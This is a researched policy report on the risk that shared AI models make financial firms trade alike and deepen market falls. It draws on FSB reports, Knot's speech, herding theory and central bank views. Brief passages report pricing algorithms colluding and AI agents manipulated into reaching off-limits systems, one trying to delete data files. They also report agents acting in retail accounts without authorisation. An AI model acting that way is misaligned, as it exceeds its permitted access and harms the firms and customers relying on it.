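# Klaas Knot, the Financial Stability Board and the risk of AI-driven herding in financial markets

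## What Klaas Knot and the Financial Stability Board said

AI-driven herding is the risk that banks, funds and other financial firms will buy, sell, lend and set prices alike because they rely on similar artificial intelligence (AI) models and data, which would make a fall in the market deeper and faster. Klaas Knot, a Dutch central banker, included herding in a short list of AI risks in a July 2024 speech. He was then chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of financial authorities. In November the FSB published a report that discusses much the same risk under the name "market correlations".

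In economics, "herding" means that traders set aside what they know and copy others. Supervisors often use the word more loosely for any similar behaviour, including that of firms that never look at one another but happen to run the same model. Knot did not define the word, and the FSB has used it in more than one way.

### The board and its chair

According to a November press release (FSB 2024), the FSB's members are the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions, international groupings of regulators and supervisors, and committees of central bank experts. Six regional groups include about 70 more jurisdictions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, hosts the FSB's secretariat in Basel.

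The FSB cannot make law. Under its charter, its activities and decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the FSB's November report, includes a notice to that effect at the front. An FSB recommendation has force only where a national authority or a standard setter turns it into a rule. The reports are also collective documents, so a statement in one is not evidence of what the chair thinks.

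In 2024, Knot was both chair of the FSB and president of De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, took over as FSB chair on 1 July 2025 and set out his priorities that month in *FSB Chair’s letter To G20 Finance Ministers And Central Bank Governors* (2025). The G20 is the group of large economies to which the FSB reports.

### The speech in Moldova

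On 11 July 2024 Knot spoke at a meeting of an IMF and World Bank constituency, a group of their member countries. *The AI adventure* (Knot, 2024) was mostly about growth and jobs. Knot hoped that AI would lift sluggish productivity, and he cited IMF estimates that it could affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in advanced economies. He called AI "neither the great villain nor the great saviour of our time". He said Americans tend to look at the opportunities in a new technology, while Europeans look at the risks and call for regulation. He asked for "a slightly more American attitude to things" and warned against stifling innovation. He didn't say whom he was addressing, but the remark seems aimed at Europe, because he was a European central banker and had just made that comparison.

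Knot then turned to financial risk, which takes up roughly a third of the speech. The FSB was updating a 2017 paper on AI, and he thought it too early to say what the update would conclude, but the emerging consensus was that the risks in the older paper remained. The most important, he said, were concentration risk (many firms relying on few suppliers), third-party risks (dependence on outside providers), "possible increases in herding behaviour", and model risk (the danger that a model is wrong or that nobody can explain its output).

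Knot did not otherwise mention herding by name. He described it as "possible" and attributed the point to a consensus about an existing paper. He did not say who would copy whom, or in which markets.

Knot came closest to describing a mechanism in a passage on new forms of interconnectedness. He said autonomous trading agents, programs that trade with little human involvement, might interact and create new dynamics in markets. He mentioned studies in which pricing algorithms learned to collude on higher prices without communicating. Such collusion sustains profits at other people's expense, which is a different danger from herding, where traders push a price in the same direction at the same time. Knot added that interdependencies may be especially strong if few companies supply the data and models, as appeared to be the case for generative AI. He said its many applications all seemed in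 practice to rest on "only a handful of models, perhaps just three or four".

Knot tied his remark about three or four models to interdependencies in general, and mentioned herding only as an item on a list. He did not quite say that many users relying on a few models could make similar trades, though a listener could easily infer it.

Knot gave the figure of "three or four" as an impression, hedged it twice and cited no source. The FSB drew a more mixed picture four months later. It called concentration in the market for generative models a significant and growing concern. But of three possible bottlenecks in the supply chain for large language models (training, cloud services and hardware), it judged training the most competitive and hardware the most concentrated. It also counted 98 text-generation models with over 100,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, a public repository, in late April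 2024. Downloads are a poor guide to what banks and funds use, so the count does not refute Knot, but it suggests that his figure is better read as a remark about the market leaders than as a measurement.

Knot was optimistic and relaxed about how to respond. He said many AI risks were familiar ones "wearing new disguises" and that regulators had good tools. The FSB's work was "purely analytical" at that stage. It was not developing policy options or coordinating among standard setters, though it stood ready to do what was needed. His reassurance applies less well to herding than to the other risks he listed, because he named concentration, third-party dependence and interconnectedness as risks for which authorities already have frameworks, but not herding.

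Knot also seems to have said little about the subject to governments. He wrote to finance ministers and central bank governors for the G20 meeting of 25–26 July 2024, two weeks after the Moldova speech. The FSB's summary of that letter (2024) listed high debt, weaknesses among financial firms other than banks, diverging monetary policies and stablecoins (crypto-assets meant to hold a fixed value) pegged to foreign currencies, but not AI. According to Risk & Compliance's *FSB Chair calls for renewed focus on implementation* (2025), his letter of February 2025 was mainly about vigilance in uncertain times and putting agreed reforms into practice. Any claim about Knot's own view therefore has to rest mostly on the Moldova speech, which contains only five words on herding.

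### The report of November 2024

The FSB published its update on 14 November 2024. It said the update revisited its 2017 report on AI and machine learning in financial services because adoption had widened and, above all, because of generative AI. FSB staff and members drew on member jurisdictions' experience, existing research and meetings with outsiders, including a round table held jointly with the OECD. The press release names Knot as chair and quotes no one.

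The sentence about colluding algorithms appears in almost the same words in Knot's speech and the FSB's report, so the speech probably drew on the FSB's work in progress. In the report, the FSB placed the sentence under "misalignment", its heading for AI systems that do not work as intended or within the law, well away from its discussion of market correlations.

The FSB defines financial stability as the capacity of the global financial system to withstand shocks without disruptions severe enough to damage the real economy. It defines a vulnerability as a property of the system that reflects a build-up of imbalances, may make a shock more likely, and may lead to disruption when a shock occurs. When the FSB describes common AI models as a source of vulnerability, it means that they could worsen the effects of a shock, not that it predicts one.

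The report singles out four AI-related vulnerabilities for their potential to increase systemic risk:

- dependence on third parties, and concentration among the companies that provide AI services;
- market correlations;
- cyber attacks;
- model risk, together with poor data quality and weak governance.

Compared with Knot's July list, this one merges concentration with third-party dependence, adds cyber risk, and replaces herding with "market correlations". The new term is broader, covering trading, lending and pricing that move together for any reason. The FSB used "herding" for only one possible cause, firms imitating one another's choice of data and models. By this definition, a market could show strong AI-driven correlations without herding, for instance if every firm had separately bought the only product good enough for the job.

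The FSB describes the risk in conditional terms almost throughout. Widespread use of common models and data "could lead to increased correlations in trading, lending, and pricing", which "could amplify market stress". The FSB wrote that the extent of the risk depends on how firms use the technology. The vulnerability could grow significantly if they widely use language models to develop investment strategies and guide risk management, but the effect on correlations is "likely to be minimal" if they mostly use them to draft documents, train staff and look things up. The FSB also said that AI could make markets more diverse by helping firms build customised strategies.

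The FSB was cautious partly because it had too little data to say how likely AI-driven herding was. Some national authorities had data on the use of AI by the firms they regulate, but the FSB described these data as irregular snapshots of narrow sets of institutions, and authorities knew even less about unregulated firms. The FSB could not say how central AI was to the core business of banks, insurers and asset managers. Its report explains why shared AI models might make firms trade alike, but the section on market correlations reports no episode in which this happened.

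Its recommendations are correspondingly mild. The FSB, the standard setters and national authorities "may wish to" do the following:

- consider ways to close the gaps in data about AI use, for example through surveys, reporting by regulated firms and public disclosures;
- assess whether existing rules and supervision deal adequately with the vulnerabilities in the report;
- consider ways to strengthen their own ability to supervise AI, for example by sharing information and good practice across borders and sectors.

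None of these calls for a bank or a fund to change anything, and none focuses on correlations. The FSB press release is firmer in tone and describes a report that "calls on" the authorities to act. Readers who learned of the report from the news may well have thought it more forceful than it is. The FSB itself addressed the point about data in an October 2025 monitoring report.

### The claim after Knot

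Under Bailey, the FSB turned to what individual firms should do. From 10 June to 22 July 2026 it consulted on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a "menu" of 12 voluntary practices. Four concern how a firm's board and managers govern AI across the organisation. The other eight cover the life of an AI system, from risk assessment and model choice to testing, human oversight, cyber security and supplier management. The FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard and, as the law firm Orrick (2026) noted, did not develop them to address frontier AI, the most capable models, although some would help there too.

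In 2026 the FSB repeated the four vulnerabilities from 2024 and, some pages later, restated the second as "homogeneous behaviours and correlated outcomes". It wrote that reliance on common models, datasets or infrastructure can lead to correlated behaviour across institutions, "amplifying risks like herding and procyclicality". Procyclical behaviour, such as selling because prices have fallen, reinforces whatever the market is already doing. The FSB had described herding in 2024 as a reason why firms end up with the same models, but now described it as something that the same models make worse. The discussion of correlation, which had its own section in 2024, is now the last of six bullet points under third-party risk.

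Individual firms are poorly placed to detect herding. A bank can check whether a supplier's model is accurate, explainable and secure, and it can plan for the supplier's failure, but it cannot see which models its competitors run or how those models would respond to the same bad news. Even if every firm followed all 12 practices, the market as a whole could still depend on one model. The FSB had recognised this difficulty in 2024, when it wrote that market correlations "play out across firms" and that consistent monitoring could help authorities act early. Better Markets, an American advocacy group, drew a similar distinction in its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, calling the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution" before turning to its reservations.

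The FSB wrote the practices for firms, so it would be unfair to blame them for this, but they cannot serve as its answer to the correlation problem. Its messages to the G20 that summer focused on other risks. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, published on 31 August, Bailey (2026) warned of a possible disorderly correction in markets and of the risks from frontier AI. In its press release on the letter, the FSB (2026) identified the effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern. It also reported Bailey's worry that growing leverage, meaning investment with borrowed money, could make a future fall worse at a time of high share prices, concentrated markets and "AI-related optimism". The release does not mention herding through common models. The optimism is that of investors who buy shares and other assets tied to AI. They can all crowd into the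 same trade without an AI model making any decisions, so evidence of an AI bubble is not evidence for the risk on Knot's list.

The final text of the practices appeared on 15 October 2026, and Bailey sent them to the G20 that month. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reported that safe adoption of AI would remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in the following year. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), there are still 12 practices, they are still voluntary, and the FSB used the consultation to add material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. Tests at a large life insurer illustrated one new concern. People could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach systems that were off limits, and one agent tried to delete data files. The practice closest to addressing common models is the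 one on outside providers, in which the FSB asks a firm to consider, among other things, how concentrated its own supply chain is.

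## How similar AI models could make firms trade alike and deepen a market fall

The FSB's argument about market correlations relies on *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, a 2020 paper by Gary Gensler, then a professor at MIT and later chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and his research assistant Lily Bailey. They argued that broad adoption of deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, may make the financial system more uniform and interconnected. Vereckey reports in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance* that they thought models built on the same datasets would probably make highly correlated predictions. The FSB cites them for that point. According to Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, they presented the link to systemic risk as a hypothesis.

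The FSB does not set its argument out as a list, but it has four premises:

1. Firms adopt similar models and data.
2. Similar models give similar outputs.
3. Firms act on those outputs with real money.
4. The market cannot absorb the matching trades without a large move in price.

All four conditions have to hold at once. Many banks could use the same model to summarise documents without moving any price, and many funds could sell the same share on the same morning without causing a sharp fall if pension funds were willing to buy it.

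### What counts as herding

Suppose a company reports unexpectedly good profits and two funds buy its shares. Each fund is reacting to the public news, not copying the other, and their buying moves the price towards what the company is now worth. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious" herding and regard it as efficient. It is not herding in the strict sense.

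Strict herding, by contrast, can be rational for each person yet bad for the group. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. They all start out thinking that restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51 per cent to 49), and each has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person infers the first one's tip, sees that it cancels her own, and chooses A because of the slight initial odds in its favour. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up in what is almost certainly the worse restaurant.

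The harm arises because investors' private information goes unused. In a similar model that Bikhchandani and Sharma describe, each investor's private signal is right 55 per cent of the time. The crowd settles on the wrong choice about 43 per cent of the time, hardly better than one person deciding alone, who would be wrong 45 per cent of the time.

Fund managers may also copy others to protect their reputations, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else looks less foolish than one who loses it alone. Banerjee contrasts his account with a 1990 paper by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers gain by convincing an employer or client that they are right. Some economists have objected that herds should disappear once investors can see market prices. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, replied that herds can still form if investors don't have to act in a fixed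 order. In experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), AI models relied mostly on their own information rather than copying others.

Suppose that two funds use the same language model to read central bank statements, and the model mistakes a routine phrase for a hint of higher interest rates. Both funds sell bonds. This is common-model correlation rather than strict herding, because neither fund watched the other. It is still harmful, because the sales push the price away from its proper level and the funds that might have disagreed are making the same mistake. The only difference from the good-news case is that the shared reading is wrong, which may not be obvious at the time. Trading data alone may not be enough to tell the cases apart either. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) noted that earlier studies had labelled clusters of similar trades as herding, although a common reaction to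 public announcements could explain them just as well.

Collusion of the kind Knot mentioned is harmful, but it is not herding. For example, several trading firms' algorithms might all learn to keep a wide gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Their customers would lose money, but the market would not necessarily fall, so evidence of collusion does little to support the FSB's argument about correlations.

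### Why firms might choose the same models

The FSB gives four possible causes. Firms may imitate one another. A supplier's model may improve as more people use it, which attracts still more users (a network effect). Only a few models may be good enough for the job. And suppliers may not disclose their training data, so customers of different suppliers may rely on the same sources without knowing it.

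Firms could more plausibly copy each other's choice of AI model than each other's day-to-day trades. Bikhchandani and Sharma thought it unlikely that investors see each other's holdings of a single share soon enough to copy them. A firm's choice of software lasts much longer and is probably easier to find out. Firms could therefore herd once, when they buy the model, and then trade alike for years without watching each other's trades.

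Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) describes two more causes in its account of Gensler's argument. People who trained together tend to think alike and may build similar models. Regulatory limits on what AI may do could also push firms towards a few large suppliers with spotless reputations.

The growth of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, is the main trend that could make firms less reliant on the same models. The FSB lists competitive open models, along with demand for models specialised in one task, among the forces that could reduce concentration. Open models give firms more choice, but they do much less to address the other causes of similarity. Developers often release the parameters but not the training data, so firms may be unable to tell whether their models learned from the same sources. A bank that adapts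 a model with its own data usually still starts with one that a technology firm trained. Most large language models also share the same basic architecture, and many learned partly from the same collections of web pages. The FSB adds that the overlap could grow as AI-written text spreads online and ends up in the training data of later models.

Figures on general AI use suggest that concentration is high. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites data showing that one provider had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, and that three providers took 88 per cent of companies' spending on AI models. These figures fit Knot's remark about "three or four" models better than the FSB's count of downloads did. But they cover consumers and companies in general rather than trading desks, and a fund has more reason than most customers to want a model its rivals lack.

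### What a small correlation does to the total

Common models matter for markets because even weak similarity adds up. Imagine 100 firms, each of which places a net order that is random from day to day, positive when it buys and negative when it sells. Each order averages zero and has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of €10 million. Write N for the number of firms, σ for the standard deviation of one firm's order and ρ for the correlation between any two firms' orders. Then:

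total variance = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this. If the firms are independent, ρ is zero and the buying and selling mostly cancel out. Any positive correlation adds a term to the variance for each of the many pairs of firms.

| Correlation between any two firms | Standard deviation of the total order | Equivalent number of independent firms |
|---|---|---|
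| 0 | €100 million | 100 |
| 0.05 | about €244 million | about 17 |
| 0.3 | about €554 million | about 3 |
| 1 | €1,000 million | 1 |

The last column is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], a measure that Kohli also uses. At a correlation of 0.3, the average order of 100 firms varies about as much as the average order of three independent firms. Adding more firms barely reduces this variation, because the measure cannot exceed 1/ρ.

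The effect on extreme days is larger still. If the totals follow a bell curve, 100 independent firms will sell more than €500 million net on about one day in 3.5 million, compared with about 2 per cent of days at a correlation of 0.05 and 18 per cent at 0.3. Yet a supervisor who compared the firms two at a time could easily conclude that their trading was unrelated, because at a correlation of 0.05 one firm's orders would explain only a quarter of one per cent of the variation in another's.

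The formula applies equally to buying and selling. It does not show that AI raises ρ. Whether AI does so depends on how similar the models' answers are and what the firms do with them.

### Do similar models give similar answers?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that a gap between the asset's price and its fair value could explain, because trades that close such a gap are useful. They then compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models and found that they were correlated, more strongly among more capable models. The paper's variance figures imply an average correlation of nearly one half.

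Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference, though with so few models, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the result suggests that a firm cannot count on getting different answers just by changing supplier, and that a larger choice of models is less reassuring than it seems.

Agreement between models can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with a single asset and replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to fair value. The researchers then gave every AI trader, in every round, eight comments claiming that its estimate of fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were AI models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. This is an extreme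 case of shared error, since real traders rarely all read the same false story with nobody contradicting it.

The FSB noted that customised strategies could reduce this agreement, and Kohli's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. He assumes that 40 per cent of the variation in an AI adviser's views comes from the individual client's circumstances. At the present concentration among chatbot providers, the views of any number of clients behave like those of about 2.0 independent investors. Spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers raises the figure only to 3.5. Raising the client-specific share to 80 per cent, with the providers as they are, would raise it to about six. On these assumptions, tailoring the advice diversifies views more than adding providers does, provided that the tailoring changes what the client buys and not just how the chatbot words its advice.

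### From answers to orders

The FSB worried less about language models that firms use mainly for internal tasks, because a model's output affects prices only when someone trades on it. In a policy note based on a report for a European Systemic Risk Board committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues cite evidence that asset managers use AI mostly to support decisions that people make. They also warn that people may trust a model too much and follow it blindly, in which case human approval of a trade adds little independent judgment.

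Firms using different AI models may still not produce a diverse set of orders, and a supervisor who only counted the installed models could miss this. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated a market with 15 trading agents, five from each of three families of small open-weight models. They kept this mix fixed and varied the wording of the news. When an announcement of job cuts came with an explanation instead of the bare facts, agents using the Mistral model traded on 75 per cent of their opportunities, up from 14 per cent. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent, and the market as a whole went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders.

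The reverse happened in Li and Bandyopadhyay's other early test, about a company raising money. New wording greatly changed which models traded but left net orders almost the same (29 net sells against 26), because the families' reactions offset one another. In a later study of six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts shifted an average of 21 per cent of trading decisions from one family to another, or 14 per cent when the researchers reworded the texts. The models were small, the market was artificial, and which families gained often depended on the wording. Still, it seems sound to conclude that the models trading at a given moment are what matter, and a list of suppliers does not identify them.

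### When selling forces more selling

Every seller needs a buyer, as Bikhchandani and Sharma point out, so a whole market cannot sell at once. The damage depends on how far the price must fall before someone outside the selling group will buy. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's first experiments, standing orders were always sufficient to meet the agents' trades, and the price stayed between 99.5 and 100 however one-sided the trading became. A net sale of €554 million might barely move prices in a large government bond market but push them down sharply in a thinly traded corporate bond.

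Debt makes it harder for a market to absorb sales, because a fall in prices can make indebted investors sell. Suppose a fund has assets of 100 and debts of 90. Its own capital, or equity, is 10, and its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 10, the most its lenders allow. If prices fall by 1 per cent, its assets are worth 99 and its equity shrinks to 9, so its leverage rises to 11. With equity of 9, the fund may hold assets of only 90, so it has to sell 9 and use the money to repay debt.

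A fall of 1 per cent has thus forced the fund to sell about 9 per cent of its portfolio. If its sales and those of similar funds push the price down by another 1 per cent, it must sell a further 8.1. The spiral fades if each round of selling lowers the price by less than the fall that triggered it. If each round lowers the price by more, the spiral grows until new buyers appear. This procyclical selling can happen even when every fund is obeying a sensible limit and none has copied a rival or misread the news.

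This can all happen without AI. Kohli recalls that in October 1987 investors had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", formulas that called for selling as prices fell. AI matters if it makes such sales faster or more likely to coincide. The FSB warns that models tuned to similar risk-management standards can assess risks alike and so reinforce market swings. Funds that would have reached or reviewed their limits at different times may then sell within the same hour.

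Kohli's simulation suggests that timing may matter more than shared opinions. He compared AI advisers that check every client's risk daily with older automated advisers that check each client every 21 trading days, on a staggered schedule. Both had the same view of the market, but extreme market-wide selling was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with daily checks. Spreading clients over more AI providers barely changed this selling. Combining varied risk rules, trades spread over several days and a limit on the advisers' share of trading cut it by 63 per cent.

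This seems at odds with Ross and colleagues' results, where a shared false belief was enough to badly distort the price. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two simulations work. Kohli's advisers make modest adjustments to a mix of 20 shares and cash, so a shared opinion mostly moves money from one share to another. Ross and colleagues' traders have only one asset, so a shared opinion acts entirely on that asset's price. Shared models may therefore be most dangerous to individual shares or narrow markets, while shared selling rules may be most dangerous to the market as a whole. Neither simulation measures what real funds do.

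### Withdrawals, kill switches and circuit breakers

Bank deposits can behave similarly. The FSB notes that companies increasingly use partly automated systems to manage their cash, which could respond in real time to news about a bank or to better interest rates elsewhere, while payment systems are moving towards instant transfers at any hour. A bank can pay out a few large deposits from its reserves, but if many companies' systems withdraw money in response to the same report, it may have to sell bonds or other assets quickly, which spreads the strain to financial markets.

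Each depositor also has more reason to leave if others are leaving, which economists call a strategic complementarity. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) presents a game-theoretic model in which AI makes crises faster and more severe through several channels, including strategic complementarities, common data and speed. The result does not require the AI systems to make mistakes. Better information and faster reactions can themselves make a run worse, because a system that predicts other depositors will leave has good reason to leave first.

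A kill switch, which immediately stops an automated trading system, usually protects a single firm. But if many firms use their switches together, any offers to buy that their systems were making disappear just when sellers need them, and the FSB warns that this could deepen the stress. Firms with similar models may also discover the same fault at the same time. Cecchetti and colleagues expect abrupt reactions when institutions realise that their models are not working.

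A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone after a large price move, so no firm has to leave the market while the rest carry on selling. The pause gives people time to check whether a story is true and gives buyers time to arrive. It should work best against a shared error and helps less with debt. The fund in the example still has leverage of 11 when trading resumes, and must sell unless the price has recovered or its lenders have eased their demands. A trading halt on an exchange also does not stop depositors from moving their money.

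The FSB thinks circuit breakers and transparency requirements could help, along with better data and monitoring. The transparency requirements probably need the most careful design. If firms told supervisors which models and risk rules they use, supervisors could find common weaknesses before a crisis. But publishing firms' trades promptly to the whole market could make strict herding easier, because it would let funds see the trades and copy them.

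## What the BIS, the IMF and national supervisors say

Financial authorities broadly agree that AI could make a market fall worse, but they disagree about how. Officials at the BIS and the US Federal Reserve worry that firms will rely on the same few models, while a senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) worries more about speed. They also disagree about whether existing rules are adequate. All of them treat AI-driven herding as something that could happen but hasn't yet.

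### Shared models or speed

The BIS's version is the closest to the FSB's. The BIS devoted a chapter of its June 2024 annual report to AI and central banks, and that year five economists, including Iñaki Aldasoro and Leonardo Gambacorta of the BIS, wrote a paper on how AI changes the financial system. Gambacorta (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, summarised the paper's argument at a conference in Frankfurt, speaking for himself and not for the BIS. In this account, simple rule-based programs already mattered for financial stability in the 1987 crash, and machine learning then made data and models more uniform. Generative AI adds dependence on a few suppliers, which leads to "model, data and algorithmic herding" and so to more uniform behaviour. This is herding in the loose sense. Gambacorta's slides don't estimate how much more uniform behaviour has become.

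The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its advisory scientific committee reached a similar view in a report published in December 2025 (ESRB, 2025). In it, Cecchetti and colleagues list five features of AI that could amplify existing risks: few providers and high barriers to entry, model uniformity, difficulty of monitoring, excessive trust, and speed. They compare reliance on a few pre-trained models (models that a technology firm has already trained) with lenders' reliance on a few credit-scoring models.

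Cecchetti and colleagues also argue that AI models may all underestimate the same extreme losses, because they learn from a history that contains few crises. Citing other researchers, they say the danger then comes when information about such losses arrives, which may be before anyone has lost money. Investors who had all relied on the same low estimate would have reason to pull out at the same time. If so, a supervisor might learn very little from years in which similar models caused no trouble.

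Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised herding in a February 2025 speech. He returned to it on 16 November 2026 in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), which he described as his fourth speech in a year devoted only to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely. Manipulated inputs extend the usual concern about honest errors to deliberate attacks, in which someone trying to move a market would have to mislead a few models instead of many traders.

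Tobias Adrian of the IMF described a different risk in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), a speech on 30 June at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. He noted that programs already do much of the trading in shares, currencies and the most traded government bonds. Generative AI makes it quicker to write and test a trading strategy, so firms can introduce and withdraw strategies sooner. Adrian worried that this speed could spread to assets that are harder to sell, many of which trade directly between two parties rather than on an exchange. He added that AI agents dealing with one another might collude, and that regulators might find this hard to detect. He did not mention shared models or herding.

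Adrian's speech was short, so he may have left out shared models without rejecting the idea. IMF staff had looked at AI and market data at more length in October 2024. Still, the remedy depends on whether the main problem is similarity or speed. A wider range of models should reduce similarity, but if speed is the main problem, firms with quite different models could still do damage by withdrawing from a thin market within the same few minutes.

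Officials at the Bank of England have held both views. Jonathan Hall is an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the British financial system. In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he said his intuition was that neural networks, the technique behind deep learning, would raise correlations. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024) lists his two main themes as other risks, namely that deep-learning models are unpredictable and that a model told only to maximise profit could collude or destabilise the market. His emphasis seems to have changed little since then. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in November 2026 that he had warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

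In her Sintra speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, considered how AI agents would affect cyber risk, markets and payments. Her first concern about trading was that agents may "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" and so amplify volatility when markets are under stress (quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

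The ECB has moved towards a third channel, dependence on shared AI providers. *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), published in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* in May 2024, said that widespread adoption might increase herding and market correlation. The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks. One bank might use a provider's model to detect fraud while another bank used it to score borrowers. Their decisions would have little in common, so this would not be herding, but both banks could be in difficulty if the provider failed.

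### How near the danger is

In May 2024, the ECB thought European financial firms were in the early stages of adopting AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). In October 2025, Hall told the British parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk at present from the use of AI in markets. He named herding as one of the potential risks to monitor, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

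The authorities sounded more anxious by late 2026, but their judgement of how much AI was being used in trading had changed less than their tone. Barr said in his November speech that firms were not yet widely using generative AI for autonomous trading. That month the FPC similarly judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions remained limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

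Business Quarter also gives figures from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, published in October. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46 per cent of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22 per cent and had broad autonomy at 2 per cent. These figures support the FPC's view that broad autonomy is rare, but they cover agents of all kinds and do not show how much agents trade.

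The main change in between was in the technology. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, pointed to more sophisticated agents, open-weight models, and recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups. Cecchetti and colleagues thought that the main risks on their list could emerge with AI that already existed. On that view, firms would only have to give existing systems more authority, which they could do quickly, so a low figure for autonomous trading today offers little reassurance about the next few years.

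The risk may be more immediate for bank deposits. Barr shared the FSB's worry about automated withdrawals and said major banks had already found AI agents trying to act in retail accounts without authorisation that the banks could verify. This does not amount to a run, but because these agents work for customers, a survey of what banks and funds have installed would probably miss them.

Herding is also rarely the authorities' main worry about AI. Breeden's "most proximate" concern was cyber security, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*. Adrian spent the first part of his speech on the share prices and debts of AI companies. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB stressed cyber threats, reliance on a few providers, high valuations and growing debt. *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (Coglianese,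 2026) reported that 87 per cent of the contacts in the Federal Reserve's own survey named AI as a salient risk, but the worries it listed were cyberattacks, complex financing and a slowdown in AI earnings. Barr himself added herd-like trading a few days later. The survey figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people in finance fear herding.

The Bank of England's report describes a recent case of funds with similar positions moving a market. Hedge funds pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, often with borrowed money. Market intelligence suggested that their efforts to reduce debt had helped push up French bond yields, which rise when bond prices fall. The effects on other markets were limited, and the Bank did not attribute the selling to AI. The case is still a useful comparison because it shows that supervisors can sometimes identify a crowded trade and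 that such trades form without language models.

### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

Most financial rules are technology-neutral: they apply equally whether a person, a formula or an AI model makes the decision. A bank must hold capital against losses however it chose its loans, and traders may not manipulate prices, whatever tool they use. The relaxed view is that these rules are enough. Knot leaned towards this view when he called many AI risks familiar ones in disguise. The ECB's position in 2024 was similar, since Leitner and colleagues thought targeted initiatives might be needed only for concerns the current framework could not handle. According to Seers (2026), the Bank of England insisted for years that its existing frameworks were sufficient.

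There are good reasons for this. Limits on borrowing reduce forced selling whatever caused prices to fall, and rules that name a technology can soon go out of date. Existing rules also let a regulator hold someone responsible. In 2024, Hall warned that heads of trading would answer for what their algorithms did and called for rigorous testing, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*

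The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that Breeden had rejected the charge in a letter, saying that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations and that its tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs. Two months later at Sintra, she moved closer to the critics' view. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, adding that having a person check everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. She also said that "we must keep asking" whether technology-neutral rules remain sufficient, according to AGCC's *market watch bank of england issues market maltdown warning over ai*, but she did not say that they had failed.

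Cecchetti and colleagues take a position between the two. They think recalibrating existing tools is "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient, starting with the capital and liquid assets that banks must hold. Liquidity rules, for instance, may need to allow for faster withdrawals. But they think risks such as model uniformity and concentration among AI providers may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework for banks.

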